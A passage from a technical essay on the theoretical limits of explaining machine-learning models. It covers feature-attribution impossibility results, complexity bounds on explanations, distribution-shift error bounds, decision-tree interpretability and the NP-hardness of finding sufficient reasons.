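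Nobody knows which kind of curve a large language model has. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so the only way to show that a network has a short approximate explanation is to find one and measure its error.

### Feature attributions and random guessing

Some impossibility results allow for error from the start. The best known concerns feature attribution methods, such as the widely used SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which explain a single decision by scoring each input feature's contribution. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that these scores can be no better than random guessing for working out how a model behaves.

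The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x is the input to explain and x′ is a reference input called the baseline. SHAP averages over many baselines. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of its scores for each model.

A model with a single feature can show the problem. Suppose two lenders score applicants by income, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and a certain applicant's income is 1. Lender A's score equals the income. Lender B's score rises to 2 at an income of 0.5, then falls steadily to 1 at an income of 1. Both models give 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so any complete method gives income an attribution of +1 for both. The applicant wants to know whether earning a little more would help. It would raise Lender A's score and lower Lender B's.

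Now consider any test that sees only the attribution and answers "more income helps" or "it doesn't". It may use chance. If it answers "helps" with probability p when it sees +1, it is right about A with probability p and right about B with probability 1 − p. Call the test's lowest success rate over all models like A its sensitivity, and its lowest success rate over all models like B its specificity. Then

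$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\;\le\;1$$

The main theorem in the preprint version, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), takes this form. Someone who ignores the attribution and randomly answers "helps" 90% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1. These add up to 1, so guessing already reaches the theorem's limit. The theorem rules out even a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, which is wrong 40% of the time in both directions.

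The result assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of x that we are asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that differ near x but compensate further away. Bilodeau and colleagues describe the required richness as moderate and note that neural networks easily have it. Models that are linear in income aren't rich enough. For them, f(x) − f(x′) is the slope times x − x′, so the sign of the attribution shows whether more income helps, and the test is always right.

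The theorem allows the test to make errors, but it is a worst-case result over models. One pair like A and B is enough to prove it, however rare such pairs are among the networks people train.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, take the theorem as a warning about what happens when the assumptions are too general. They also show how to narrow them. Their result is about methods that are complete and linear, give a score of zero to features that never matter, and change only gradually when the model changes. For such methods, the scores equal the model's slope at x times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder of at most

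$$\frac{L_x\,d\,M}{2}$$

Here M is the largest curvature of the model, d is the number of features and L<sub>x</sub> measures how sensitive the method is to changes in the model. The scores are exact when M is zero and nearly exact when M is small. An attribution is therefore informative about slopes if we know M is small.

They also blame the axioms, arguing that completeness is too restrictive, and propose keeping only linearity. This gives more freedom in designing scores, but I don't think it avoids the applicant's problem. In their main worked example, if the model depends on only one feature, that feature's score is the model's output, and the output at a single point doesn't show whether it is rising or falling there.

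Smoothness by itself is not enough. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that misleading SHAP scores also occur in models that are Lipschitz-continuous or differentiable. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, explain why. They call an explanation informative if it makes the set of functions that f might be less complex, where complexity means roughly how well functions in the set can fit random labels. Whether an explanation passes depends on what we already know about f:

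| Explanation | Not informative if f could be | Informative if f is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the slope at x) | any differentiable function | a function with low slopes and low curvature |
| SHAP | any decision tree | a shallow decision tree |

A differentiable function can rise at x and start falling immediately afterwards, so its slope at x doesn't constrain it anywhere else. But if the slope at x is 1 and the curvature is at most 2, the function must keep rising for a distance of at least 0.5.

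Günther and colleagues conjecture that if a function has useful explanations of this kind at every input, it must already be simple. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), a blog post, similarly complains that the guarantees hold in simple settings where few people need an explanation. Günther and colleagues also doubt that current methods are adequate for Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. But their results suggest that a developer could remedy this by disclosing a limit on the model's curvature, or by certifying that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of x.

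Another kind of failure arises when several models fit the data equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, considers strongly correlated features, such as income and spending. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, while another may produce one that relies mainly on spending. Any fixed ranking of the two features is wrong about one of the models, so if both models are equally likely, the ranking is wrong half the time. Here too, the result includes an error rate, and it is too high for a small tolerance to allow.

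Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. They find that this can outperform more complex attribution methods. The loan applicant needs only one more query, at an income of 1.1, where lender A's score rises to 1.1 and lender B's falls to 0.8.

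## Restricting which inputs count

Most of the inputs a model could receive never occur. An image classifier accepts every possible grid of pixels, and nearly all of those grids look like static. If errors count only on inputs that do occur, a much shorter explanation may be good enough, and some lower bounds on its length no longer apply. But the explanation may then fail if different kinds of inputs start to occur.

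### Inputs that never occur

In Theorem 2.16, Rao claims that an explanation with zero error needs a budget of K(f), the full complexity of the model. Rao bases this on the claim in Lemma 2.15 that the smallest achievable error is above zero for every budget below K(f). For worst-case error, the lemma follows from the same argument as the Complexity Gap Theorem. But Rao also applies it to average error, for which it is false.

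For a counterexample, let D be the uniform distribution over the 20-bit strings that start with 0. The model f outputs 0 on all of these strings, and a coin toss decides its output on each of the other 524,288. K(f) is then typically about 524,000 bits. The explanation "always 0" takes only a few bits, and its average error is zero because it is wrong only on strings that have zero probability under D.

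Rao's proof handles distributions like this separately. Rao constructs a function f′ that matches f on the support of D and follows a simple rule elsewhere, and argues that f′ is simpler than f. Rao calls this a contradiction, reasoning that f′ plus a list of corrections would describe f in fewer than K(f) bits. But here the corrections are the coin tosses, which alone take about 524,000 bits. f′ can be simpler than f without contradiction because they are different functions.

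The lemma does hold for a finite set of inputs if D gives each of them a nonzero probability, because every mismatch then increases the average error. With real-valued inputs, the lemma can fail even if D covers the whole input range. Suppose D is uniform between 0 and 1, and f outputs 1 at a single number with 1,000 random decimal digits and 0 everywhere else. K(f) is about 3,300 bits, but the probability of drawing that number is zero, so "always 0" again has an average error of zero.

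For a finite set of inputs, the correct version of Theorem 2.16 is that the least budget for zero average error is

$$k_{\min}=\min\{\,K(g) : g(x)=f(x)\ \text{whenever } D(x)>0\,\}$$

An explanation that matches the model f on every input in the support never needs many more bits than there are inputs in the support, however complicated f is elsewhere. The argument is similar to the one for covering codes. Suppose only 1,000 of the 2<sup>20</sup> strings can occur. A random table matches f on all of them with probability 2<sup>−1000</sup>, so a list of about 2<sup>1014</sup> random tables is long enough to contain a match for every possible set of 1,000 strings and every possible assignment of outputs to them. The explanation can then be the matching table's position in the list, which takes about 1,014 bits, and it doesn't have to record which strings can occur. If the outputs on those 1,000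 strings follow no pattern, the counting bound from the previous section shows that the explanation can't be much shorter.

### Data with few dimensions

Real-valued data usually have infinitely many possible values, so counting the support doesn't help. Rao's Theorem 3.17 uses the support's box-counting dimension instead. To find it, cover the support with small boxes and see how the number of boxes grows as they shrink. Halving the side of the boxes doubles the number needed to cover a curve and quadruples the number needed for a surface. In general it multiplies the number by 2 to the power of the dimension, d<sub>B</sub>. Rao's theorem is that an explanation with average error at most δ under D needs a length of at most

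$$O\!\left(\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\right)^{d_B}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

The proof reuses the earlier grid of cubes but keeps only the cubes that contain data and gives each a constant output. This limits the error on every input in the support, which is more than the theorem requires.

Rao's example is a model with 1,000 inputs whose data lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, so the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000. With L = 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the construction needs about 10<sup>22</sup> boxes instead of about 10<sup>2200</sup>, but 10<sup>22</sup> is still too many for a readable explanation. A model with only ten inputs needs about a trillion boxes, ten billion times fewer than Rao's example. The difference arises because a box with a given side length has a much longer diagonal in 1,000 dimensions than in ten, so a model with more inputs needs smaller boxes.

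The theorem may also give no improvement if the data are only close to the surface, because box-counting dimension is a limit as the boxes shrink. Even a little noise in all 1,000 directions makes the data's dimension 1,000. This needn't matter for a fixed tolerance. If every input lies within 0.01 of the surface and L = 1, replacing an input with the nearest point on the surface changes the model's output by at most 0.01.

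Smoothness is a more serious assumption. Rao states the theorem for any model, but the proof assumes "without loss of generality" that the model is Lipschitz, because a Lipschitz function can approximate other functions with negligible extra error. The approximation may need a huge Lipschitz constant L, however, and L doesn't appear in the final formula. Suppose the data lie along a line segment, so that d<sub>B</sub> is 1, and a coin toss decides whether the model outputs 0 or 1 on each of a million equal pieces of the segment. For a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives about 33 bits, up to a constant factor, while the counting bound gives about 531,000. A Lipschitz function that comes within 0.1 of this model on average has an L of around a million.

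The formula isn't strictly wrong, because the O allows any constant factor, and for a single model that factor may depend on the model. But then it is almost empty. The model is a perfect explanation of itself with length K(f), so the required length for a single model never exceeds a constant anyway. A useful bound has to hold for all models with the same L, and it then includes L:

$$\left(\frac{L\sqrt d}{2\delta}\right)^{d_B}\ \text{boxes, up to a constant}$$

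Low-dimensional data make a model easier to explain if its output also changes slowly along the data. Models that store many unrelated facts don't meet that condition.

### Good in one neighbourhood, bad in another

Local explanations restrict the inputs further, to a neighbourhood of a single input x<sub>0</sub>. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods each find the linear function with the lowest average loss over a neighbourhood, defined as a distribution of altered copies of x<sub>0</sub>. The methods differ in how they measure loss and in which copies they use. LIME makes copies by setting some features to zero, SmoothGrad by adding random noise, and Integrated Gradients by scaling the whole input towards zero.

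Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let G be the class of permitted explanations and ℓ the loss on a single input. The distance between the model and the class is the worst-case loss of the best explanation in it:

$$\mathrm{dist}(f,G)=\min_{g\in G}\ \max_{x\in X}\ \ell(f,g,x)$$

The theorem is that any explanation g* whose largest loss is at most ε on some neighbourhood of x<sub>0</sub> has a largest loss of at least dist(f, G) on another neighbourhood of x<sub>0</sub>.

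The proof takes x<sub>adv</sub> to be the input in X where g* has its largest loss. The second neighbourhood is the line segment from x<sub>0</sub> to x<sub>adv</sub>, with all points equally likely. The largest loss on this segment is the worst-case loss of g* over X, which is at least dist(f, G) by definition. The proof does not depend on how accurate g* is in the first neighbourhood.

The theorem is about the largest loss, although the methods it covers minimise an average. The same construction can fail for averages. Suppose f has one input variable and is 0 from x = 0 to x = 0.999, then rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1. The best straight-line explanation has a worst-case error of about 0.5. The explanation "always 0" is perfect near x<sub>0</sub> = 0. From x = 0 to x = 1, its largest error is 1, as the theorem requires, but its average error is only 0.0005.

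The result holds again if the neighbourhood puts all its probability at or very near x<sub>adv</sub>, because the average loss is then about as large as the maximum. But such a neighbourhood may contain nothing close to x<sub>0</sub>, which is strange for a neighbourhood of x<sub>0</sub>. If 90% of the probability has to stay where the explanation is accurate, the guaranteed average loss falls to a tenth of dist(f, G).

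Suppose only realistic neighbourhoods count. The proof still works if we choose x<sub>adv</sub> from realistic inputs and allow the line to x<sub>adv</sub>, but dist(f, G) must then also be a maximum over realistic inputs. The guaranteed loss may then be very small. For example, if a model is within 0.01 of a straight line on every realistic input and erratic elsewhere, the theorem guarantees a loss of only 0.01.

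The theorem still matters when the model bends within the realistic range, as lender B's did in the previous section. That lender's score rises from 0 to 2 as income goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 1 at an income of 1. A straight line that exactly fits the falling part predicts a score of 3 at an income of 0, where the real score is 0. The theorem guarantees that any straight line is wrong by at least 0.75 somewhere in the range. Measuring average error instead of worst-case error doesn't remove the problem. The line that fits the falling part is wrong by 1.5 on average for applicants with incomes between 0.2 and 0.3, who are not unusual.

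Han and colleagues also tested the effect on ordinary neighbourhoods. They trained a neural network to predict countries' life expectancy from data such as health spending and immunisation rates, and used seven methods to explain its predictions for 100 test points. They then altered the features that each method rated least important, which should barely change the prediction if the method is good. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when they set those features to zero, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best when they added random noise instead. The choice of test inputs therefore determined which explanations looked faithful, even though no one had searched for a worst case. Setting features to zero may produce combinations that no real country has, in which case doing well on that test is little evidence of faithfulness on real data.

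When f is in the class G, dist(f, G) is zero and the theorem is vacuous. Han and colleagues use this case to check methods. Given a linear model and enough variation in the inputs, a method that returns linear explanations should recover the model everywhere.

### How far a shift can raise the error

An explanation is usually tested on one distribution and used on another. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, calculates what happens when the inputs shift towards a region A where the explanation does badly. The shifted distribution mixes the old one with a share λ of inputs from A:

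$$\tilde D=(1-\lambda)\,D+\lambda\,D(\cdot\mid A)$$

Li compares two predictors, the true model of the data and one based on the explanation, by their losses on real outcomes. Their average losses on D differ by at most ε<sub>0</sub>, but within A the explanation's loss is higher by at least δ on average. On the shifted distribution, the explanation's loss therefore exceeds the model's by at least λδ − ε<sub>0</sub>. If f supplies the outcomes instead, the comparison measures faithfulness. The model's loss is then zero, the explanation's loss is its disagreement with f, and the lower bound rises to λδ.

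Li describes the required shift as small, but its minimum size depends on how much the error must rise. For yes/no outputs, the average error rises by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs. Raising the error by ten percentage points therefore requires a total variation distance of at least 0.1.

The theorem also assumes that the region A exists and has positive probability under D. Li justifies this with the principle that an explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. But in the coin-toss example above, all of those inputs have probability zero. Reweighting D, the kind of shift Li considers, can't give them positive probability, so the error stays at zero. Errors appear only if the shift adds strings that never occurred before.

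Li's remedy is to combine a set of explanations instead of relying on one. Li reports that this improves accuracy, which may well be right. But the theorem still covers the combined explanation, because it also produces one prediction for each input. If those predictions are systematically wrong in some region, the same calculation applies.

A useful upper limit comes from asking how much more likely any input becomes. Suppose no input is more than r times as likely under the new distribution D′ as under D. Then

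$$E_{D'}(f,g)=\sum_x D'(x)\,d(f(x),g(x))\;\le\; r\sum_x D(x)\,d(f(x),g(x))=r\,E_D(f,g)$$

If the error was 0.1% and some inputs become 100 times more likely, the error can therefore rise to at most 10%. For example, suppose an explanation of a customer-service model is wrong only about refund disputes, which are 0.1% of messages. If a billing fault makes refund disputes 100 times as common, the explanation is wrong about 10% of messages, even though neither it nor the model has changed.

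The error can rise this much under Li's kind of shift. For example, if A has a probability of 0.1%, λ is 10%, and the explanation is wrong on every input in A and no others, then the shift makes inputs in A 100.9 times as likely and raises the error from 0.1% to 10.09%.

For a yes/no model, knowing different things about the new distribution gives very different guarantees:

| What is known about the new distribution | Upper limit on the error if it was 0.1% before |
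|---|---|
| Its total variation distance from the old one is at most 1% | 1.1% |
| No input is more than 10 times as likely | 1% |
| No input is more than 100 times as likely | 10% |
| It contains only inputs that occurred before | 100% |

If the error was exactly zero on a finite set of inputs, it stays zero in the last three rows, because none of them allows inputs that never occurred before. The first row allows such inputs up to a total probability of 1%, so the error can rise from 0 to 1%. Without that limit, r is infinite and the error can rise from 0 to 100%. Someone who chooses inputs deliberately can make r far larger than ordinary drift would.

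### Accuracy under every distribution

For a yes/no model, requiring a single explanation to be accurate under every input distribution, so that shifts don't matter, amounts to requiring exact faithfulness. If the explanation g is wrong on even one input, its error is 1 under a distribution that always produces that input.

Bressan and colleagues study a weaker requirement. Every distribution must have an accurate decision tree, but the tree can depend on the distribution. The questions in the trees come from a base class H. For points in space, H might be the halfspaces, and each question would be which side of a flat boundary the point is on.

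A model is approximable by H if, for every distribution D and every tolerance ε > 0, some finite tree, however deep, has an average error of at most ε. It is interpretable by H if there is also a rate R(ε), the same for every distribution, such that a tree of depth R(ε) achieves that error once ε is small enough. The threshold for ε may depend on D. If depth R(ε) is enough for every D and every ε, the model is uniformly interpretable.

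The function that outputs 1 on one 20-bit string s and 0 on all others shows how demanding this is. Each question asks for one bit.

| Requirement | Least tree depth |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement on every string | 20 |
| At most 10% error under every distribution | 18 |
| At most 10% error, all strings equally likely | 0 |

A depth of 18 is needed when s has a probability of 13% and the 20 strings that differ from s in one bit share the rest equally. If the tree tests at most 17 bits on the path s takes, at least three of those strings reach the same leaf as s. If that leaf outputs 0, the tree is wrong on s. If it outputs 1, the tree is wrong on the other strings that reach it, which have a total probability of at least 13%. A depth of 18 is enough for every distribution. If s has a probability of 10% or less, a tree that always outputs 0 is within the error tolerance. Otherwise, a tree can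 compare 18 bits of the input with s, and some choice of those bits gives an error below 9%.

### Disks, lines and a thin shell

Bressan and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a ball, which in two dimensions is a disk. The model outputs 1 for points within distance 1 of the centre and 0 for points outside.

First suppose that each question can only compare the horizontal coordinate with a threshold. The centre of the disk and a point two units above it have the same horizontal coordinate, so every tree gives them the same output. If the two points are equally likely, every tree has an error of at least 1/2, so the disk isn't approximable.

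If a question can be which side of any straight line a point is on, the disk becomes approximable. The proof uses nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each point the label of the closest example in a list. With enough examples, a version of this method is accurate under any distribution. It also divides the plane into cells with straight edges, which a finite tree can reproduce.

But the number of lines grows as the data concentrate near the edge of the disk. Bressan and colleagues say only that they expect this, though a short calculation confirms it in two dimensions. Suppose half the probability is spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 − α and half around a circle of radius 1 + α. In any direction from the centre, the tree can separate the inner point from the outer one only if some line passes between them. A single line does this for at most 4√α of the circle's 2π radians.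 In the remaining directions, the tree misclassifies one of the two points. To keep the error at 10% when α is one millionth, a tree needs at least 1,257 different lines and a depth of at least 11. When α is one trillionth, it needs more than 1.25 million lines and a depth of at least 21. The depth has no upper limit as α shrinks, even though the tolerance stays at 10%, so the disk isn't interpretable.

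Suppose no input falls in the thin shell between distances 1 and 1.01 from the centre. The boundary of a regular 24-sided polygon fits inside this shell, so the polygon separates the disk from everything outside without error. Five questions about lines through the centre are enough to find which of the 24 sectors a point is in, and one more determines which side of that sector's edge it is on. A tree of depth 6 therefore makes no errors under any distribution that avoids the shell, whereas the disk had no guaranteed depth before the shell was excluded.

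Bressan and colleagues generalize this to a ball in any number of dimensions, using a many-faced solid instead of a polygon. The depth depends only on the number of dimensions and the thickness of the shell, but it can be very large. In ten dimensions, a solid that fits between radius 1 and radius 1.01 needs more than 90 million faces. A thin shell can also contain most of the inputs. In 1,000 dimensions, a shell this thin contains more than 99.99% of the volume of the ball of radius 1.01.

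### Why any guaranteed rate becomes a constant

A guaranteed depth could conceivably grow with the required accuracy in many ways, such as logarithmically, polynomially or exponentially. Bressan and colleagues prove that none of these is the true growth rate if H has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points for which the questions in H can produce every possible pattern of answers. For halfspaces in d dimensions, it is d + 1. For every model and every such H, exactly one of three cases holds:

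1. The model is not approximable by H.
2. The model is approximable but not interpretable by H.
3. Some constant depth κ is enough for every distribution and every tolerance above zero.

The proof concerns how deep a tree must be to do slightly better than guessing, for example to have an error of at most 40%. Either the required depth has no upper bound across distributions, or one depth t is enough for every distribution.

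Suppose that for every depth, some distribution requires a deeper tree for 40% error. Then no rate R(ε) works, however fast it grows, because we can build a mixture of distributions on which it fails. The mixture gives weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to distributions D<sub>1</sub>, D<sub>2</sub>, D<sub>3</sub> and so on, where D<sub>n</sub> requires a depth of more than R(0.4 · 2<sup>−n</sup>) for 40% error. No input is more than 2<sup>n</sup> times as likely under D<sub>n</sub> as under the mixture. By the ratio bound above, a tree with an error of 0.4 · 2<sup>−n</sup> on the mixture has an error of at most 40% on D<sub>n</sub>, so its depth must exceed R(0.4 · 2<sup>−n</sup>). This holds for every n, so the rate fails at arbitrarily small tolerances, and the model is in the second case.

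Suppose one depth t is enough for 40% error under every distribution. The rest of the proof is a form of boosting, which combines many rules that are slightly better than guessing into one accurate rule.

For any finite set U of inputs, every distribution over U has a tree of depth t that is right at least 60% of the time. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, we can therefore pick trees at random so that, on each input in U, the chosen tree is right with probability at least 60%. If we pick enough trees this way, their majority vote is right on every input in U. The number of trees needed, m, depends on t and the VC dimension but not on the size of U. H has to be simple for this step because m comes from uniform convergence, which guarantees that the share of sampled trees that are right is close to its expected value on all inputs at once.

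A single tree can compute the majority vote of all the trees. To build it, we attach a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first, a copy of the third to each leaf of the resulting tree, and so on, then label each final leaf with the majority answer. The depth is at most m · t.

Finally, let U be a large sample from D. Uniform convergence, applied again but now to inputs, guarantees that every tree of depth m · t has nearly the same error on U as on D. The combined tree makes no errors on U, so its error on D is at most ε. A smaller ε requires a larger sample, but the depth stays at m · t.

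This is why a guaranteed rate collapses to a constant. Any rate at all, even one that grows absurdly fast, rules out the first possibility, and the second possibility then supplies a constant depth. If H has an infinite VC dimension, the argument gives a weaker result. When a tree of depth t always achieves an error of 1/2 − γ, the depth for error ε is at most about

$$\frac{t}{2\gamma^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}$$

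With t = 3 and γ = 0.1, this is about 590 for an error of 1% and about 930 for 0.1%. Bressan and colleagues don't know whether a constant depth is always possible in this setting too.

### What a constant depth can hide

A tree of depth 1 can approximate a model to within any positive tolerance, under any distribution, even when no finite tree computes the model exactly. In an example from Bressan and colleagues, the inputs are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the model outputs 1 only on 0. Each question in the tree asks whether the input is between 1 and some n. No finite tree can separate 0 from every other number, because some numbers are larger than every n it uses. But every distribution gives very little probability to sufficiently large numbers, so one question with a large enough n keeps the error within the tolerance. In this example, the impossibility result therefore holds only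 for exact faithfulness.

Exact and approximate trees differ less than this example suggests, at least when the inputs can be listed one by one. Bressan and colleagues prove that the models in the third case are then exactly those that a finite tree could compute without error if it could also use limits of questions in H. In the example, "is it between 1 and n?" becomes "is it at least 1?" in the limit as n grows, and that limit question alone computes the model exactly. So when a constant depth must work under every distribution, tolerating error adds very little beyond these extra questions.

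The theorem covers only yes/no models. It could apply to whether a language model refuses a request, but not directly to the probabilities it gives to thousands of possible next tokens. A finite VC dimension is also a weak guarantee of simplicity, since many neural networks of a fixed size have one. A tree with three tests, each computed by a large network, would count as shallow. The theorem also proves that trees exist but doesn't show how to find them.

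The middle case can't occur for models that run on computers. A transformer with a fixed vocabulary and a limited context length has a finite number of possible inputs. If such a model is approximable, then for a distribution that gives every input a nonzero probability, some tree meets a tolerance below the smallest of those probabilities. A single error would exceed that tolerance, so the tree makes no errors and works for every other distribution too. Every approximable transformer of this kind is therefore uniformly interpretable in this technical sense, though the constant may be far too large for anyone to read the tree.

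## How hard it is to find an explanation

Most hardness results prove that finding an explanation is NP-hard, like the earlier problem of finding the best-fitting parity rule. An algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem could be used to efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding variable values that make a logical formula true. The results therefore assume that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP).

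Most of these results concern explanations of a single decision, which list the features that settled it.

### Sufficient reasons

Suppose a model f takes n yes/no features and gives a yes/no answer. A sufficient reason for its answer on an input x is a set S of features such that f gives the same answer on every input that agrees with x on S. These inputs are called the completions of S. A sufficient reason therefore gives a rule that is exactly faithful on every input it applies to, but doesn't predict f's answer on the others.

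Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, give the example of a model that detects three consecutive zeros in an eight-bit string. On the string 01000010 it outputs 1. The third, fourth and fifth bits are a sufficient reason because they are all zero, so the model outputs 1 whatever the other five bits are. The fourth, fifth and sixth bits are another sufficient reason.

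A reason is locally minimal if dropping any one of its features leaves a set that is no longer a reason, but a locally minimal reason may not be the smallest one. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, or both a steady job and no debts. For an applicant with all three, "steady job and no debts" is locally minimal, but "guarantor" is a smaller reason.

If the model is a decision tree, a locally minimal reason is easy to find. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard algorithm, which starts with all n features and repeatedly drops any feature whose removal leaves a sufficient reason. Each check is quick because it only looks for a leaf with the opposite answer whose path is compatible with the remaining features. When no single feature can be dropped, no group of features can be dropped either,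 because a sufficient reason stays sufficient when features are added.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for decision trees, as Arenas and colleagues report from earlier work. This matters little for a tree small enough to read, because the features on the path x takes are already a sufficient reason. In a tree of depth 6, that path has at most six features.

### When only realistic inputs count

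*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) considers a decision tree that distinguishes images of the digits 0 and 1. A few pixels may determine the tree's answer for every real image of a 0 or 1. But they may not be a sufficient reason, because the remaining pixels can be filled in to make pictures of cats or other digits, and the tree may classify one of those differently.

Their remedy is a second model, a detector π that outputs 1 on inputs it takes to be in-distribution. A set S then has to work only on inputs that the detector accepts:

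$$\text{for every completion } z \text{ of } S:\quad \pi(z)=1\;\Rightarrow\; f(z)=f(x)$$

Every reason that was sufficient over all inputs remains sufficient, and shorter ones may be sufficient too. But finding a locally minimal reason for the tree, which took polynomial time over all inputs, becomes NP-hard when the detector is a neural network.

The proof of a more general theorem by Amir and colleagues shows why. Suppose we want to explain the answer h(x) of a neural network h over all inputs. We can use a decision tree that outputs 1 on x and 0 on everything else, and a detector that accepts exactly the inputs on which h's answer differs from h(x). (The detector can also accept x without affecting the result.) A completion then counts against S exactly when h changes its answer. The in-distribution reasons for the tree are therefore the same as the reasons for h over all inputs, so they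 are at least as hard to find.

Locally minimal reasons are hard to find for neural networks, because a network can compute any logical formula. Suppose a network h computes a formula that is false at x. If the formula is never true, h never changes its answer, and the only locally minimal reason is the empty set. If the formula is true somewhere, the empty set is not a reason. An efficient method for finding locally minimal reasons would therefore also be an efficient way to tell whether a formula can be true.

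The tree in this argument is trivial, and all the difficulty comes from the detector. Amir and colleagues prove the same for a broad family of explanations. Explaining a predictor together with a detector is at least as hard as explaining a model of the detector's type by itself. The theorem requires that the predictor's type can single out one input and that the detector's type can reverse its answers. (The statement as printed swaps these two conditions, but the proof uses them this way round, and trees, linear classifiers and networks satisfy both.) For three kinds of explanation, a network as detector has these effects:

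| Task | Tree, all inputs | Tree, network as detector | Linear classifier, all inputs | Linear classifier, network as detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest features to change to flip the answer | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete | polynomial | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete |
| Number of completions that flip the answer | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

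NP-complete problems are the NP-hard ones whose solutions are quick to check. The Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete problems are probably harder, because even checking a proposed reason means searching all its completions for an exception. The #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

With the detector, the hard part is making sure that a reason contains nothing superfluous. Anyone who doesn't need that can ignore the detector and use the quick algorithm for trees, since a reason that holds for all inputs also holds for realistic ones. But that reason may include most of the pixels, because it has to rule out every strange completion.

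### Why linear classifiers differ

If the detector is itself a decision tree, restricting the inputs doesn't make explanation harder. Amir and colleagues show that the tree f and its detector can merge into one model g. If f(x) is 1 for the input x being explained, g outputs 1 whenever f does or the detector rejects the input. If f(x) is 0, g outputs 1 only when f does and the detector accepts. Either way, g gives every rejected input the same output as x, so the reasons for g over all inputs are exactly the in-distribution reasons for f. We build g by attaching copies of one tree to the leaves of the other, so its size is at most roughly the product of theirs. Two neural networks can merge in a similar way.

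Two linear classifiers usually can't be merged into one. Each compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, and a combination of two such tests is usually not a single test of the same kind. This doesn't prove that explanation gets harder, since a cleverer way to merge them might exist. Amir and colleagues rule that out, assuming P ≠ NP, with a reduction from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target.

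Suppose four items weigh 7, 6, 5 and 4 kg, and each feature records whether an item is in a parcel. The classifier outputs "heavy" if the total is above 11 kg, and the detector accepts parcels of at least 11 kg. All four items together weigh 22 kg, so the output is "heavy", and we want to flip it by removing as few items as possible. Without the detector, we can remove the heaviest items first, and removing the 7 and 6 kg items leaves 9 kg. But the detector rejects a 9 kg parcel. An accepted parcel that isn't heavy must weigh exactly 11 kg, so we have to find items to keep that add up to 11 kg, such as 7 and 4.

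This is easy with four items, but nobody knows an efficient method for long lists of arbitrary numbers. The problem is hard only if the numbers also have many digits. If all the weights are whole numbers of moderate size, a table of reachable totals solves it quickly, so a pair of linear classifiers with 8-bit weights is not hard to explain in this sense.

### Checking a reason that allows exceptions

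Wäldchen and colleagues relax the requirement that every completion must get the same answer. In their version, S is sufficient with probability δ if

$$\Pr_z[\,f(z)=f(x)\mid z \text{ agrees with } x \text{ on } S\,]\;\ge\;\delta$$

where a coin toss decides each feature outside S. This corresponds to a tolerance ε of 1 − δ, with completions of S as the input distribution.

Tolerating some error can make reasons shorter. In the example with three zeros, an exact reason needs three bits, but fixing only the third and fourth bits keeps the output at 1 for 25 of every 32 completions, or 78%. The reduction can be much larger for images. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that altering a small region of an image can often change a classifier's prediction, so an exact reason may have to cover much of the image, even if the object in it is small.

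Allowing exceptions seems to make finding a reason harder in theory. For any fixed δ strictly between 0 and 1, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a reason with at most k features exists is NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete for Boolean circuits, which neural networks can simulate. The "NP" comes from having many candidate sets S, and the "PP" from checking a single candidate. One exception is enough to refute an exact reason. To refute a reason with δ = 0.9, we have to show that more than 10% of the completions are exceptions, and with 100 free features the true share may differ from 10% by as little as one part in 2<sup>100</sup>.

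Nobody needs that much precision. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore add a gap γ. A check must accept sets that reach δ and reject sets below δ − γ, but may give either answer in between. Random sampling is then enough. In an earlier version of the work, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, show that

$$\frac{2\ln 3}{\gamma^2}$$

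runs of the model on random completions give the right answer at least two times out of three. For a gap of five percentage points, that is 879 runs, and about 11,000 runs reduce the chance of a mistake to one in a million. These numbers don't depend on the size of the model or the number of features. No such shortcut works for an exact reason, because a sample will almost certainly miss a single exception among 2<sup>100</sup> completions.

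### Finding a reason that allows exceptions

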